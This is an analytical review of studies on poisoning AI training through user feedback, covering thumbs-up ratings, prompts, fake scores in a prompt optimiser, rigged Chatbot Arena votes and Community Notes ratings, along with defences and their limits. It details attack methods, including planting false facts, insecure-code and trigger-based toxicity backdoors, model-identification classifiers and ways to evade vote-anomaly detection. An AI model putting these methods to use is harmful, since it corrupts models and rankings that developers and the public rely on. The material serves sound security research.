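Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can give only two answers to a prompt, and gives the one the attacker wants with probability *p*. As with the preference labels described earlier, each approval of that answer shifts the model toward it by an amount proportional to the probability of the other answer, 1 − *p*. The attacker can approve the wanted answer only in the fraction *p* of attempts where the model gives it, so the average shift per attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

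| Chance of the wanted answer | Push per approval | Approvals in 100 attempts | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |

Disapproving the other answer whenever it appears doubles every total. KTO multiplies all these updates by the same constant at the start of training, so the same pattern holds for KTO at that point. Approving a very rare answer changes the model up to twice as much per click as approving one that appears half the time, but the attacker has to enter far more prompts before the rare answer appears.

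Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result for reinforcement learning. The size of the average gradient from a prompt is at most proportional to the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's answers. If every likely answer earns about the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if all the answers are bad. The theorem doesn't cover KTO. In experiments with two small older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text datasets contained many prompts of this kind, and reinforcement learning had little effect on the models' answers to them.

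The attacker also can't just ask the plain question and wait for the wanted description, because a model with no information about an invented animal will almost never produce it. Razin and colleagues note that language models rarely assign a probability close to 1 to a whole answer, except in extreme cases. A prompt that dictates the answer is presumably one such case.

### What control of the answer is worth

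The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, usually on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The honest examples came from UltraFeedback. A script assembled the feedback, so no one entered it by hand across hundreds of conversations.

In the first test, the team invented two animals, the wag and the drizzle, and tried to teach the model false descriptions of them. They compared the ordinary user with a privileged attacker, who can put any answer into the training data. The table shows how often the trained model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's statement than to an honest alternative.

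| Attacker's access | Attacker's statement preferred |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Elicits and rates answers | 51% |
| Same, with the plain question included in the prompt | 65% |
| Writes the answers | 97% |

The ordinary user achieved half to two-thirds of what the privileged attacker did, with the same number of poisoned examples. Besides choosing the words, the privileged attacker can attach the wanted answer directly to the plain question. The ordinary user can attach it only to a prompt that made the model produce it, and relies on the model applying what it learns there to the plain question. Including the plain question in that prompt recovered 14 percentage points.

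None of these attacks noticeably reduced the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of academic knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the privileged attack, and around 60% after the ordinary user's attacks.

### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

As the BenchDoor attack showed, a model can assign a higher probability to one answer than to another and still rarely write it. Success in a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean that the model will state the false claim unprompted.

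Hilel and colleagues therefore also asked open-ended questions and had another language model, GPT-4o, give each answer two scores, one for repeating the planted claims (weighted 70%) and one for subtler signs of their influence (weighted 30%). An answer counted as poisoned if the combined score reached 0.4, so an answer with only the subtler signs could not qualify.

By this measure, the ordinary user mostly failed to spread invented facts or false news. Success reached 16% only when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The poster reports even lower rates for large training sets, 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news. The privileged attacker succeeded in 93% of open-ended answers. Losing control of the answer text therefore reduces an attacker's success much more than the multiple-choice results suggest.

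The team trained the models for the two kinds of test differently, so some of the difference between the two measures could come from the training settings. The multiple-choice models went through the data once. For the open-ended tests, the team used a fifth of the learning rate and made three passes through the data in training, to keep KTO from making the model collapse. The privileged attacker did well on both kinds of test, so the settings did not prevent a model from learning to state a planted fact.

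Insecure code was the main exception. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that skip the check that a website is genuine, which would let someone on the same network read or alter the traffic. In open-ended programming tasks, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. One possible reason is that the change is small and familiar. Programmers often switch off this check while testing, so the model has probably seen many examples and only has to produce such code more often. An invented animal would be harder because the model has to make an unprompted claim that it has seen only in the attack. Hilel and colleagues tested only one kind of security flaw, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

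The code attack also used a lot of poisoned data. In the first version's multiple-choice test of insecure code, success rose from at most 3% to 53% when 40% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. That version concludes that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this experiment used 2,000.

The attack was weak under DPO, succeeding on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is only slightly above the 5% that an unpoisoned model scored on the invented animals, and far below the 51% to 65% under KTO. Hilel and colleagues nevertheless call the DPO results comparable to KTO, and the conference abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* states that the effects persist under both methods. Sanderson and colleagues found DPO easy to poison when the attacker could write or relabel whole pairs, so the weak result here may come from the attacker's limited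 access, the training settings, or both.

### Adding more honest feedback

Hilel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback weakens the attack. They used four false headlines about the economy, including a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index and a jump in US unemployment to 10.4%. They varied the number of poisoned examples from zero to 1,000 and the number of honest ones from zero to 10,000, and trained 240 models for each combination. Without poisoned examples, the models preferred the false headline about 34% of the time, which they attribute to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model.

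With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the false headline won 73% of the time. This is the paper's most worrying result, because only about 1% of the examples were poisoned. However, the paper's first version appears to report the same 73% for 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, a share of about 9%. If both figures are right, using ten times as many poisoned examples made no difference at that dataset size. If one is a mistake, the attack may need ten times as many ratings as the later version implies.

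The first version also allows a direct measure of dilution. The table shows how often models preferred the false headline.

| Honest examples | No poisoned examples | 1,000 poisoned examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

Five times as much honest feedback reduced the attack's gain by about 30%, although the poisoned share of the feedback fell by nearly three-quarters. Hilel and colleagues reasonably describe this protection as small. The result suggests that the attack's effect depends more on the amount of poisoned feedback than on its share of the total, though the share also matters.

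The experiment is also an easy test for the attacker. Zephyr-7B had already trained on UltraFeedback, and the team chose the dataset partly because training on it again should barely change the model. The honest examples were also unrelated to the headlines. On a real service, honest ratings of answers about unemployment would directly counteract the attacker's, but the experiment doesn't measure how much protection they would give. An attacker would probably do best with a subject that nobody else asks about, such as a small company or an invented product.

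### Attacks that use only prompts

Some attackers have even less access, because they can't rate anything. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied users whose prompts a developer collects for reinforcement learning. The attacker wants the chatbot to become abusive whenever someone mentions a particular politician.

This attack uses prompts that mention the politician and lead to abusive answers that the reward model wrongly scores as good. When the developer trains on these prompts, the high scores reinforce the abuse, as the thumbs-up does in Hilel and colleagues' attack. The attacker cannot access the developer's model or reward model, so they search for these prompts using public substitutes.

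The training set had 4,000 prompts, so poisoning 1% of it meant 40 poisoned prompts. On Llama 2 7B, an attacker who only selected existing prompts made answers 26.5% more toxic with the politician's name than without it. An attacker who also optimised the wording raised the average toxicity score from 0.078 to 0.254, an increase of 227%. Before the attack, the name made answers slightly less toxic.

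Chen and colleagues conclude that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" when a developer trains on users' prompts, whatever reward model the developer uses, but they attacked only small public classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment. The attacker's substitute was a classifier of the same general kind, so it may well have made similar mistakes. Commercial reward models are often much larger and learn from private comparisons, so a prompt that fools a public classifier might not fool them. The language models they tested were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

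Users' prompts can also affect a system whose weights never change. Some developers use a language model to improve a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. This optimiser reads batches of user requests, the chatbot's answers and their scores, and rewrites the instructions to raise future scores. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on such a system in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, using GPT-4.1 as both chatbot and optimiser. The table shows the change in the share of harmful test requests that the chatbot obeyed, which started at 7% or 8%.

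| What the attacker does | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Submits harmful requests | −2 |
| Adds imitation ratings to the text of every request | +23 |
| Same, but 90% of the requests come from a mostly harmless dataset | +10 |
| Adds imitation ratings to every request, but the developer marks where each request begins and ends | +7 |
| Controls the real score | +48 |

Harmful requests alone backfired, because the optimiser responded by instructing the chatbot to be more careful. This protection depended on which score the developer chose. When the team replaced the helpfulness score with a correctness score, harmful requests alone raised the share of such requests that the chatbot obeyed by 18 percentage points.

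The imitation ratings are the most relevant attack for an ordinary user. The attacker had no access to the real scores, but could write text that looked like a score, and the optimiser treated it as real. The developer had meant to let users submit only requests, but in effect also let them submit ratings. The attacker needed to learn which requests tended to produce harmful answers, but could do so by trying them. Marking the boundaries of each request removed about two-thirds of the effect, with almost no drawbacks.

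Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and reported the worst result from up to 50 rounds of rewriting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. With GPT-5.1, a newer model, an attacker who controlled the real score raised the share of harmful requests obeyed from about 1% to about 24%. The team did not report the imitation ratings for that model.

### From a laboratory to a commercial service

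Hilel and colleagues write in the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". They showed that a few hundred ratings of elicited answers can change a 7-billion-parameter model's preferences when the developer trains the model directly on those ratings, but they did not train a commercial model or submit feedback to a live service. Whether one user could succeed there depends on three things that developers rarely disclose.

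Sampling is one obstacle for an attacker, because a large service may collect far more ratings than it uses. Suppose that it receives ten million and trains on 100,000 chosen at random. An attacker who submits 200 can expect only two to reach the training set, and would have to submit 10,000 to expect 100 to reach it. Chen and colleagues cite an average of about 38 prompts per user in the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot. At that rate, submitting 10,000 ratings would take more than 260 ordinary users, compared with about three for 100 ratings.

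Filtering might also weaken the attack. The eliciting prompts look unusual, and an attacker who needs hundreds of ratings on one subject has to send many similar prompts. Limiting how many examples each account can contribute, or searching for near-duplicates, might remove most of them. The attacker could use many accounts and vary the wording, but would then no longer be a single user with an ordinary budget. Hilel and colleagues tested no filters, and they acknowledge that providers may already have some that stop the attack.

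The last is how the developer combines ratings with other rewards. KTO trains the chatbot directly on the answers that users approved, whereas Meta used hearts to train one of several reward models, which then scored new answers. With Meta's method, a poisoned reward model might give a high score to a false claim about a company, but the chatbot would still have to write the claim unprompted before training could reinforce it. The eliciting prompt removes this obstacle only if the developer also uses it to train the chatbot. Even then, the other reward models might give the claim a low score.

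Hilel and colleagues report that they contacted major providers about the attack. No provider seems to have replied publicly, and no independent team seems to have published a replication. The most useful replication would run elicited answers through a pipeline with a separate reward model, honest ratings on the same subject and a cap on each account, then measure how often the trained model produces the planted claim when the prompt doesn't mention it.

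## Simulated vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena know how their votes affect the scores, because the operators publish the scores and the code that computes them. People who rate answers in a chat app can only guess whether the developer trains on their ratings. Two research teams have used Chatbot Arena's recorded votes to simulate attacks on its leaderboard without altering the live rankings.

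### How a vote changes the ranking

The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It launched in May 2023, according to LMArena (2025), now called Arena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models that the site picks at random, and vote for one or call a tie. They see the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like. An attacker can therefore choose the prompt and the vote but not the models, and isn't supposed to know which models they are judging.

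The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the recorded votes, as described earlier, but they state the scores on the scale used in chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(score of B − score of A)/400</sup>)

On this scale, A should win ten times for every loss if it leads by 400 points, and 50.7% of the time if it leads by five points. Models with quite different ranks can therefore be almost equally good.

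### From votes to training data

False votes can also end up in training data. Arena publishes part of its voting data, including prompts, outcomes and the models involved, and shares some conversations in public research datasets. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it also gives conversation data to companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

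In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its preference votes, combined with rewards based on explicit criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, then reached second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. The same false votes could therefore influence both how a model behaves and how it ranks. However, a campaign of 5,000 false votes would make up only 0.1% of such a dataset, and neither of the simulations below measured how false votes affect a trained model.

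### Recognising an anonymous model

Someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), who included several of Chatbot Arena's operators, tested two ways to do this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

The simpler way to identify a model is to ask it "Who are you?" In a comparison of seven models, this revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but the full results include five other models, among them a version of GPT-4o, for which it worked less than 20% of the time. Chatbot Arena's operators also discard votes from conversations in which a model's response includes its name.

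The other way to recognize the target model's answers is to train a classifier. The team sent 22 models 200 prompts of each of eight kinds, and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. For each prompt, they trained a simple classifier to separate the target's answers from the others by their word counts. On English prompts, the classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models in their comparison, and even using only the length of an answer did better than guessing. The models were easier to tell apart on prompts about mathematics or coding, or in languages other than English. With the best kind of prompt, accuracy exceeded 95%. Collecting the answers to 200 prompts cost at most $440.

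That accuracy comes from tests in which half the answers were the target's. On a site with 129 models, as in the simulations, a random battle includes the target only 1.6% of the time. In 1,000 battles, the attacker would meet the target about 16 times and recognise it about 15 times. If the classifier also wrongly detected the target in 5% of the other battles, there would be 49 false detections, and about three-quarters of the attacker's votes would go to the wrong model.

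A company that wants to promote its own model can recognize that model's answers with near certainty instead of making an unreliable guess. Huang and colleagues point out that it could keep a record of every answer the model gives, or add a hidden statistical watermark to the text.

### Votes and interactions

Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on 1.67 million recorded votes. The simulated attacker votes for the target (or against it, to demote it) whenever they recognise it, and otherwise doesn't vote. The table counts votes separately from interactions, which are all the battles the attacker has to start, including those without the target.

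| Model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

In most of these cases, the attacker needs about 65 interactions for each vote. The vote counts seem to leave out false alarms. One attack takes 206,000 interactions, which would produce about 10,000 mistaken votes at a 5% false-alarm rate, but its vote count is 3,127. The number of interactions is therefore a better guide than the vote count to how much work an attack takes.

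Huang and colleagues write that moving a leading model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Their own results include two exceptions, GPT-4o's fall to fourth place and GPT-4o mini's rise from fourth to third with 1,236 votes. GPT-4o already had 77,509 recorded votes, more than any other model in the top five, so each new vote changed its score less. LLaMA-13B, by comparison, had only 2,443 votes. Honest votes protect a model from this attack because they count toward the same score that the attacker wants to change.

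The attack needs only somewhat more interactions when the classifier is less accurate. Raising LLaMA-13B by 50 places took 80,000 interactions with a perfect classifier and 100,000 with one that was 90% accurate.

### Using battles between other models

The attacker in these simulations makes no use of most battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes voting in all of them, because the target model's ranking depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own.

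Suppose that the target has a score of 1,000, a rival just above it has 1,005, and a third model has 800. The easiest way to see the effect is with the Elo update from chess, which adjusts two scores after each battle and ignores earlier ones. With a step size of 4, the loser gives the winner

4 × (the loser's expected chance of winning)

points. The rival should beat the third model 76.5% of the time, so a loss costs it 3.06 points. The attacker makes it lose twice.

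| | Target | Rival | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,005.0 | 800.0 |
| After the rival's first loss | 1,000 | 1,001.9 | 803.1 |
| After its second loss | 1,000 | 998.9 | 806.1 |

The target is now ahead, although it took part in neither battle. A win for the target over the rival would have narrowed the gap slightly more, by about 4.1 points, but with 129 models that pairing comes up only once in about 8,000 battles.

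The advantage grows with the number of rivals. If ten models rank just above the target, about 16% of battles include the target or at least one of those models, compared with 1.6% that include the target itself.

The real leaderboard changes much more slowly than this example suggests, because the operators refit the scores to all the votes together. Suppose the rival has 20,000 recorded votes, *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.2 over its battles, where *p* is its chance of winning, and the other scores hardly move. One loss to the third model would lower the rival's score by only about 0.03 points, so closing the five-point gap would take about 150 losses instead of two. Refitting can also change the target's score slightly. For example, if the target has often beaten the rival, those wins count for a little less once the rival's score falls.

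### What each kind of knowledge adds

Min and colleagues varied four things an attacker might know: the past votes or only the published scores, the names of the models in a battle, how often the site selects each model, and the votes other people are casting at the same time.

An attacker who has the past votes can refit the ranking for every possible vote in a battle, including a tie or no vote, and choose whichever most improves the target's position relative to the model directly above it. This attacker is close to level 3 on the knowledge scale. An attacker at level 2, who has only the published scores, can use the Elo update as an approximation. Because the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, the attacker usually votes against the model whose score is closer to the target's, which in the example above is the rival.

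The next table shows how many places the target rose from 92nd. The attacker had 20,000 votes in the first row and apparently in the others too. In the first column of results, the attacker votes only when the target appears.

| Condition | Target's battles only | All battles, using past votes | All battles, using published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows every model's name | 5 | 10 | 10 |
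| Names unknown in 10% of battles | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Names unknown in 50% of battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target appears half as often | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other people add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |

Having the past votes made little difference in most rows, and when half the names were unknown, the attacker did better without the past votes. Min and colleagues explain that the attacker with past votes adds each new vote to their own copy of the data, including votes on models they have misidentified, so their mistakes accumulate. The attacker without past votes keeps using the published scores, which those mistakes don't affect.

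Knowing which models wrote the two answers mattered much more. The knowledge scale doesn't include this because it covers only the dataset and the method used to rank the models. The site's main protection is to hide the models' names, but an attacker can partly recover them from the answers.

The effect of the target model's sampling rate depends on the attacker's strategy. If the target never appears in a battle, an attacker who votes only on the target cannot raise its rank, but one who votes in every battle can still raise it five or six places. Min and colleagues tested only reduced sampling rates for the target. Arena's current rules let it select new and leading models more often than others, which would make either strategy more efficient for a company promoting a new release.

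According to the paper's abstract, "hundreds of" new votes can improve a model's ranking. The smallest number of votes in the paper's detailed comparison is 5,000, which raised the target model by five places, or about one place per thousand votes. With 50,000 votes, the gain was 21 or 22 places.

### A more realistic test

To combine these limits, Min and colleagues built a smaller leaderboard from 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts. The attacker did not know the models' names or sampling rates, and other people voted at the same time. The attacker identified the models with a classifier trained on 4,000 answers from each model and based on RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifier identified the right model for 79% of answers to new prompts. If its errors are independent, it would correctly identify both models in about 62% of battles.

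The table shows how many places each target gained. Where there are two figures, each comes from attacks with a different set of prompts.

| Target | Starting rank | Target's battles only | All battles, using published scores | All battles, using past votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 16 | 1 | 2 | 5–6 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 11 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

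Attackers who had past votes raised the target model by about five places on average, and those who had only the published scores raised it by about three. Vicuna pulls up the first average; the other three models gained four places on average. The attacker who voted only on the target raised it by less than two places, even though the team let this attacker recognise it perfectly. Llama 2 would have risen by one place without any attack.

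Knowing the past votes doubled the attacker's gain here, unlike in the earlier tests. This may be because a ranking based on 23,000 votes is much less stable than one based on 1.7 million, so an attacker benefits more from calculating exactly what each vote will do. An attacker's gain on the live site would fall between the last two columns, because Arena releases only part of its votes.

The classifier also worked on answers from the live site. The team collected answers from three models in a mode where the user knows the models' names and votes don't count. The classifier recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers, depending on the model and the prompts. The attack still beat target-only voting after the team added five models that the classifier had never seen.

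New models now join the site almost every day, so an attacker would have to keep retraining the classifier. At the prices Huang and colleagues used, though, 4,000 answers from a commercial model would cost about $10. Halving the number of training prompts reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points.

### Smaller gains near the top

Models far down the ranking made most of the large gains. Min and colleagues also tried to promote the 22 models from Huang and colleagues' study, and on the full leaderboard the average gain was only about two places. The six of these models that started in the top ten rose by an average of 1.3 places when the attacker used past votes and 0.8 when the attacker used published scores. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under both strategies.

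Some models just below the top ten gained more, such as a version of GPT-4 that rose from 12th to 5th when the attacker used published scores. But a company whose model is already near the top should usually expect to gain about one place from this attack, which could still be valuable if it puts the model first.

### Catching dishonest voters

An attacker who votes only when the target appears leaves an obvious pattern, because they abstain from almost every battle. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical choices. The rule removed 80% of the attack's effect even when it required 100 identical choices in a row. With 129 models, there is about a 21% chance that the target is absent from 100 consecutive battles, so an attacker who starts thousands of battles will trigger the rule repeatedly. The attacker can avoid it by voting at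 random whenever the target is absent.

Random votes create a different pattern, which Huang and colleagues detect with a statistical test. The operators estimate from past data how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice, and multiply these probabilities over a user's history. They simulate many honest users and flag anyone whose history is less likely than 99% of the simulated ones. The test soon catches random voters, but it also flags about 1% of honest users, which would be nearly 4,800 people if the operators applied it to all 477,322 users in the simulation data.

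An attacker can pass this test by using the public leaderboard to imitate an honest user, voting for the higher-ranked model whenever the target is absent. Min and colleagues' attacker with access to past votes did something similar. It cast about 20% of its votes as an ordinary user would, which cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The version that used only published scores was hard to detect even without this change.

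Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores. An attacker who relies on those scores will vote differently from people who judge the answers, and the operators can test for that difference. Adding more error makes attackers easier to catch but also puts more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard. This defence would probably be weaker today, because Arena has released its ranking code and some of its votes, which an attacker could use to estimate the true scores.

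### Filtering out unlikely votes

Operators can also filter votes instead of users, which works even if an attacker spreads the votes over many accounts. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a vote if the existing scores gave the losing model a chance of winning above a set threshold.

| Discard the vote if the loser's chance of winning was above | Places gained using past votes | Places gained using published scores |
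|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 6 | 7 |

In the earlier example, the rival had a 76.5% chance of beating the third model, so only the strictest of the three rules would discard the attacker's votes. An attacker could still vote in closer battles, where no result is surprising enough to discard.

Strict filtering also distorts honest data. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the 70% rule discards every honest vote for the weaker one. The stronger model then wins every recorded vote, which exaggerates the difference between them. If a model's score is too low, whether by chance or because of an attack, the filter removes many of the honest votes that would correct it.

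### Making votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into the costs of accounts, interactions and the classifier. With no defences, one account is enough and interactions are nearly free, so the attacker pays little more than the $440 for the classifier. Requiring users to log in makes accounts more expensive, and limiting interactions per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place took 18,000 interactions, which would require 180 accounts at 100 interactions each, or 1,800 at ten each.

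A low limit need not affect many honest users. The simulation data contains an average of 3.5 votes per user, although without a login some people may appear as several users. Huang and colleagues propose basing the limit on ordinary behaviour, such as the median number of interactions. A limit at the median would affect up to half of honest users, so a somewhat higher one may be a better compromise. Huang and colleagues also warn that requiring a login might change who takes part and how they vote.

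Another proposal is to ignore or reduce the weight of votes on previously used prompts. Huang and colleagues' attacker trains a separate classifier for each prompt at about $2.20, so 18,000 new prompts would cost nearly $40,000. But the proposal wouldn't impose this cost on an attacker using Min and colleagues' classifier, which can recognise models from their answers to prompts it hasn't seen, or on a company that can recognise its own model's text. Huang and colleagues also accept that no defence would stop an attacker who could pay enough people to vote.

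### What has changed on the live site

Both teams warned the operators in 2024, months before publishing. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and by January 2025 the operators were adding logins and further bot checks. The simulations did not include all of these defences together, so they show what false votes can do once counted, not how easily an attacker could get them counted.

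Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes. In July 2025 the operators tightened their checks for repeated prompts. They now count only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. They also strengthened a filter for conversations in which users try to learn a model's name. In September 2025 they started removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 they applied their filters more consistently, which had little effect on the rankings.

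Since July 2025 the operators have given more weight to battles between models that are rarely paired, so a false vote in one of these battles may count for more than it did in the simulations. The operators also let models share a rank when the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlap. Min and colleagues ranked models by score alone, so some of the gains they measured might not appear on the public leaderboard.

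The site also has many more votes than the 1.7 million in the simulations, but the extra votes do less to protect new models. A new model starts with no votes, and the operators can list it once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. An attacker who acts soon after a release has to outweigh only the votes on that model and its closest rivals.

In Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, the operators stated that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since an attacker who votes like an ordinary user would be hard to notice. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no confirmed attack either. It describes the anomalous voters removed since September 2025 as people whose votes are arbitrary, so they could be either careless or dishonest.

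## Simulated rating manipulation on Community Notes

In Community Notes, volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write short fact-checking notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes to decide which ones everyone sees. X publishes the scoring code and releases every rating about two days after it comes in, whereas Chatbot Arena publishes its scores but only part of its votes. An outsider can therefore rerun X's scoring and get nearly the same numbers. That outsider is close to level 4 on the knowledge scale, lacking only the last two days of ratings.

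AI now writes some of the notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X's chatbot Grok also drafts some notes that contributors refine through ratings and suggestions, so ratings can change what an AI system writes, at least in individual notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed going further and training AI writers to earn high ratings, but it did not describe this as X's practice. The established risk is that false ratings change which notes people see.

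### How X scores a note

A contributor rates a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X's main scoring model predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

*μ* is the global average, *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's quality. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint, *f*<sub>u</sub>, and the note's viewpoint, *f*<sub>n</sub>. The model infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and X doesn't ask raters about their politics. The main line of disagreement is usually political.

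The global average and the typical rater's tendency are both about 0.17. For a note with quality 0.40 and viewpoint 0.3, the model predicts a rating of 0.89 from a typical rater at viewpoint 0.5 and 0.59 from one at −0.5.

X chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the recorded ratings, with a penalty for large values. It shows a note only if the quality score reaches 0.40, the note's viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks. The quality score measures approval that the raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain, so a false note that appealed equally to both sides would get a high score.

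### Why a one-sided crowd fails

If everyone who likes a note shares the same viewpoint, the model can attribute their approval either to the note's quality or to the viewpoint match. X penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint match (0.15 against 0.03), so the model counts much of the approval as viewpoint match.

Laprevotte (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026) calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to its score. The table uses these penalties to compare two crowds of typical raters who all rate a note Helpful. The scores are approximate because the raters' own values are held fixed, whereas X refits everything together.

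| Helpful ratings | All raters at 0.5 | Half at 0.5, half at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Fourteen raters split evenly between the two viewpoints are enough to push a note's score past 0.40, but no number of raters who all have a viewpoint score of 0.5 can do it. An attacker who buys a thousand accounts and has them all rate like partisans of one side therefore fails.

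The formula protects less well against moderates who all lean the same way, because their viewpoint scores are near zero and explain little of their approval. X therefore also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side.

### Manufacturing agreement

The defence depends on the inferred viewpoints being genuine, but an account's viewpoint is inferred only from its past ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied attackers who exploit this in two phases. Each account first rates existing notes as a person with some chosen viewpoint would. Once the accounts appear to disagree with one another, they all rate the target note Helpful, and the scoring model treats their support as agreement between opposing viewpoints.

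The attacker must know roughly how people of different viewpoints would rate a note, but there is no public data for the newest notes. Selvam and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict a note's quality and viewpoint from its wording. They used notes written up to September 2024 for training and notes from November 2024 to January 2025 for testing. The predictions were only moderately accurate, but accurate enough for the simulated attack to work.

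The team used X's public data from January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They added 100 simulated accounts, gave them target viewpoints evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5, and had each one rate 100 randomly chosen notes. When they reran the scoring, the accounts' inferred viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They did all this offline, without manipulating any notes on the live site.

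### How many notes fewer than ten ratings could move

Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push each note's quality score above 0.40. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. At each step they added whichever rating raised the score most, then recalculated. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

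| Notes with a quality score below | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "Not Helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The percentage is of notes less than two weeks old that scored below the median of 0.24, not of all 1.85 million notes in the dataset. The paper's introduction adds that these notes' scores rested on at least ten ratings. The figure also assumes accounts with viewpoints as extreme as −1 and 1, which some real raters have but the simulated accounts never reached. For the viewpoints they did reach, the figure is 7.0%.

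Almost all the vulnerable notes in the lower half scored between 0.13 and 0.24. The attackers could move very few notes in the lowest quarter and none that raters had clearly rejected, so a low-effort attack can't promote every false claim.

A score below the median doesn't always mean a note is bad. Suppose a note's ratings average 0.45 after subtracting the global average, the raters' tendencies and the viewpoint match. With ten ratings, it scores just under 0.24 because of the penalty, but with 72 similar ratings it would pass 0.40. Laprevotte found that about a third of the 529,847 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the quality threshold would eventually pass if they kept getting similar ratings. Promoting one of these would display a decent note early, which is less harmful than displaying a false one.

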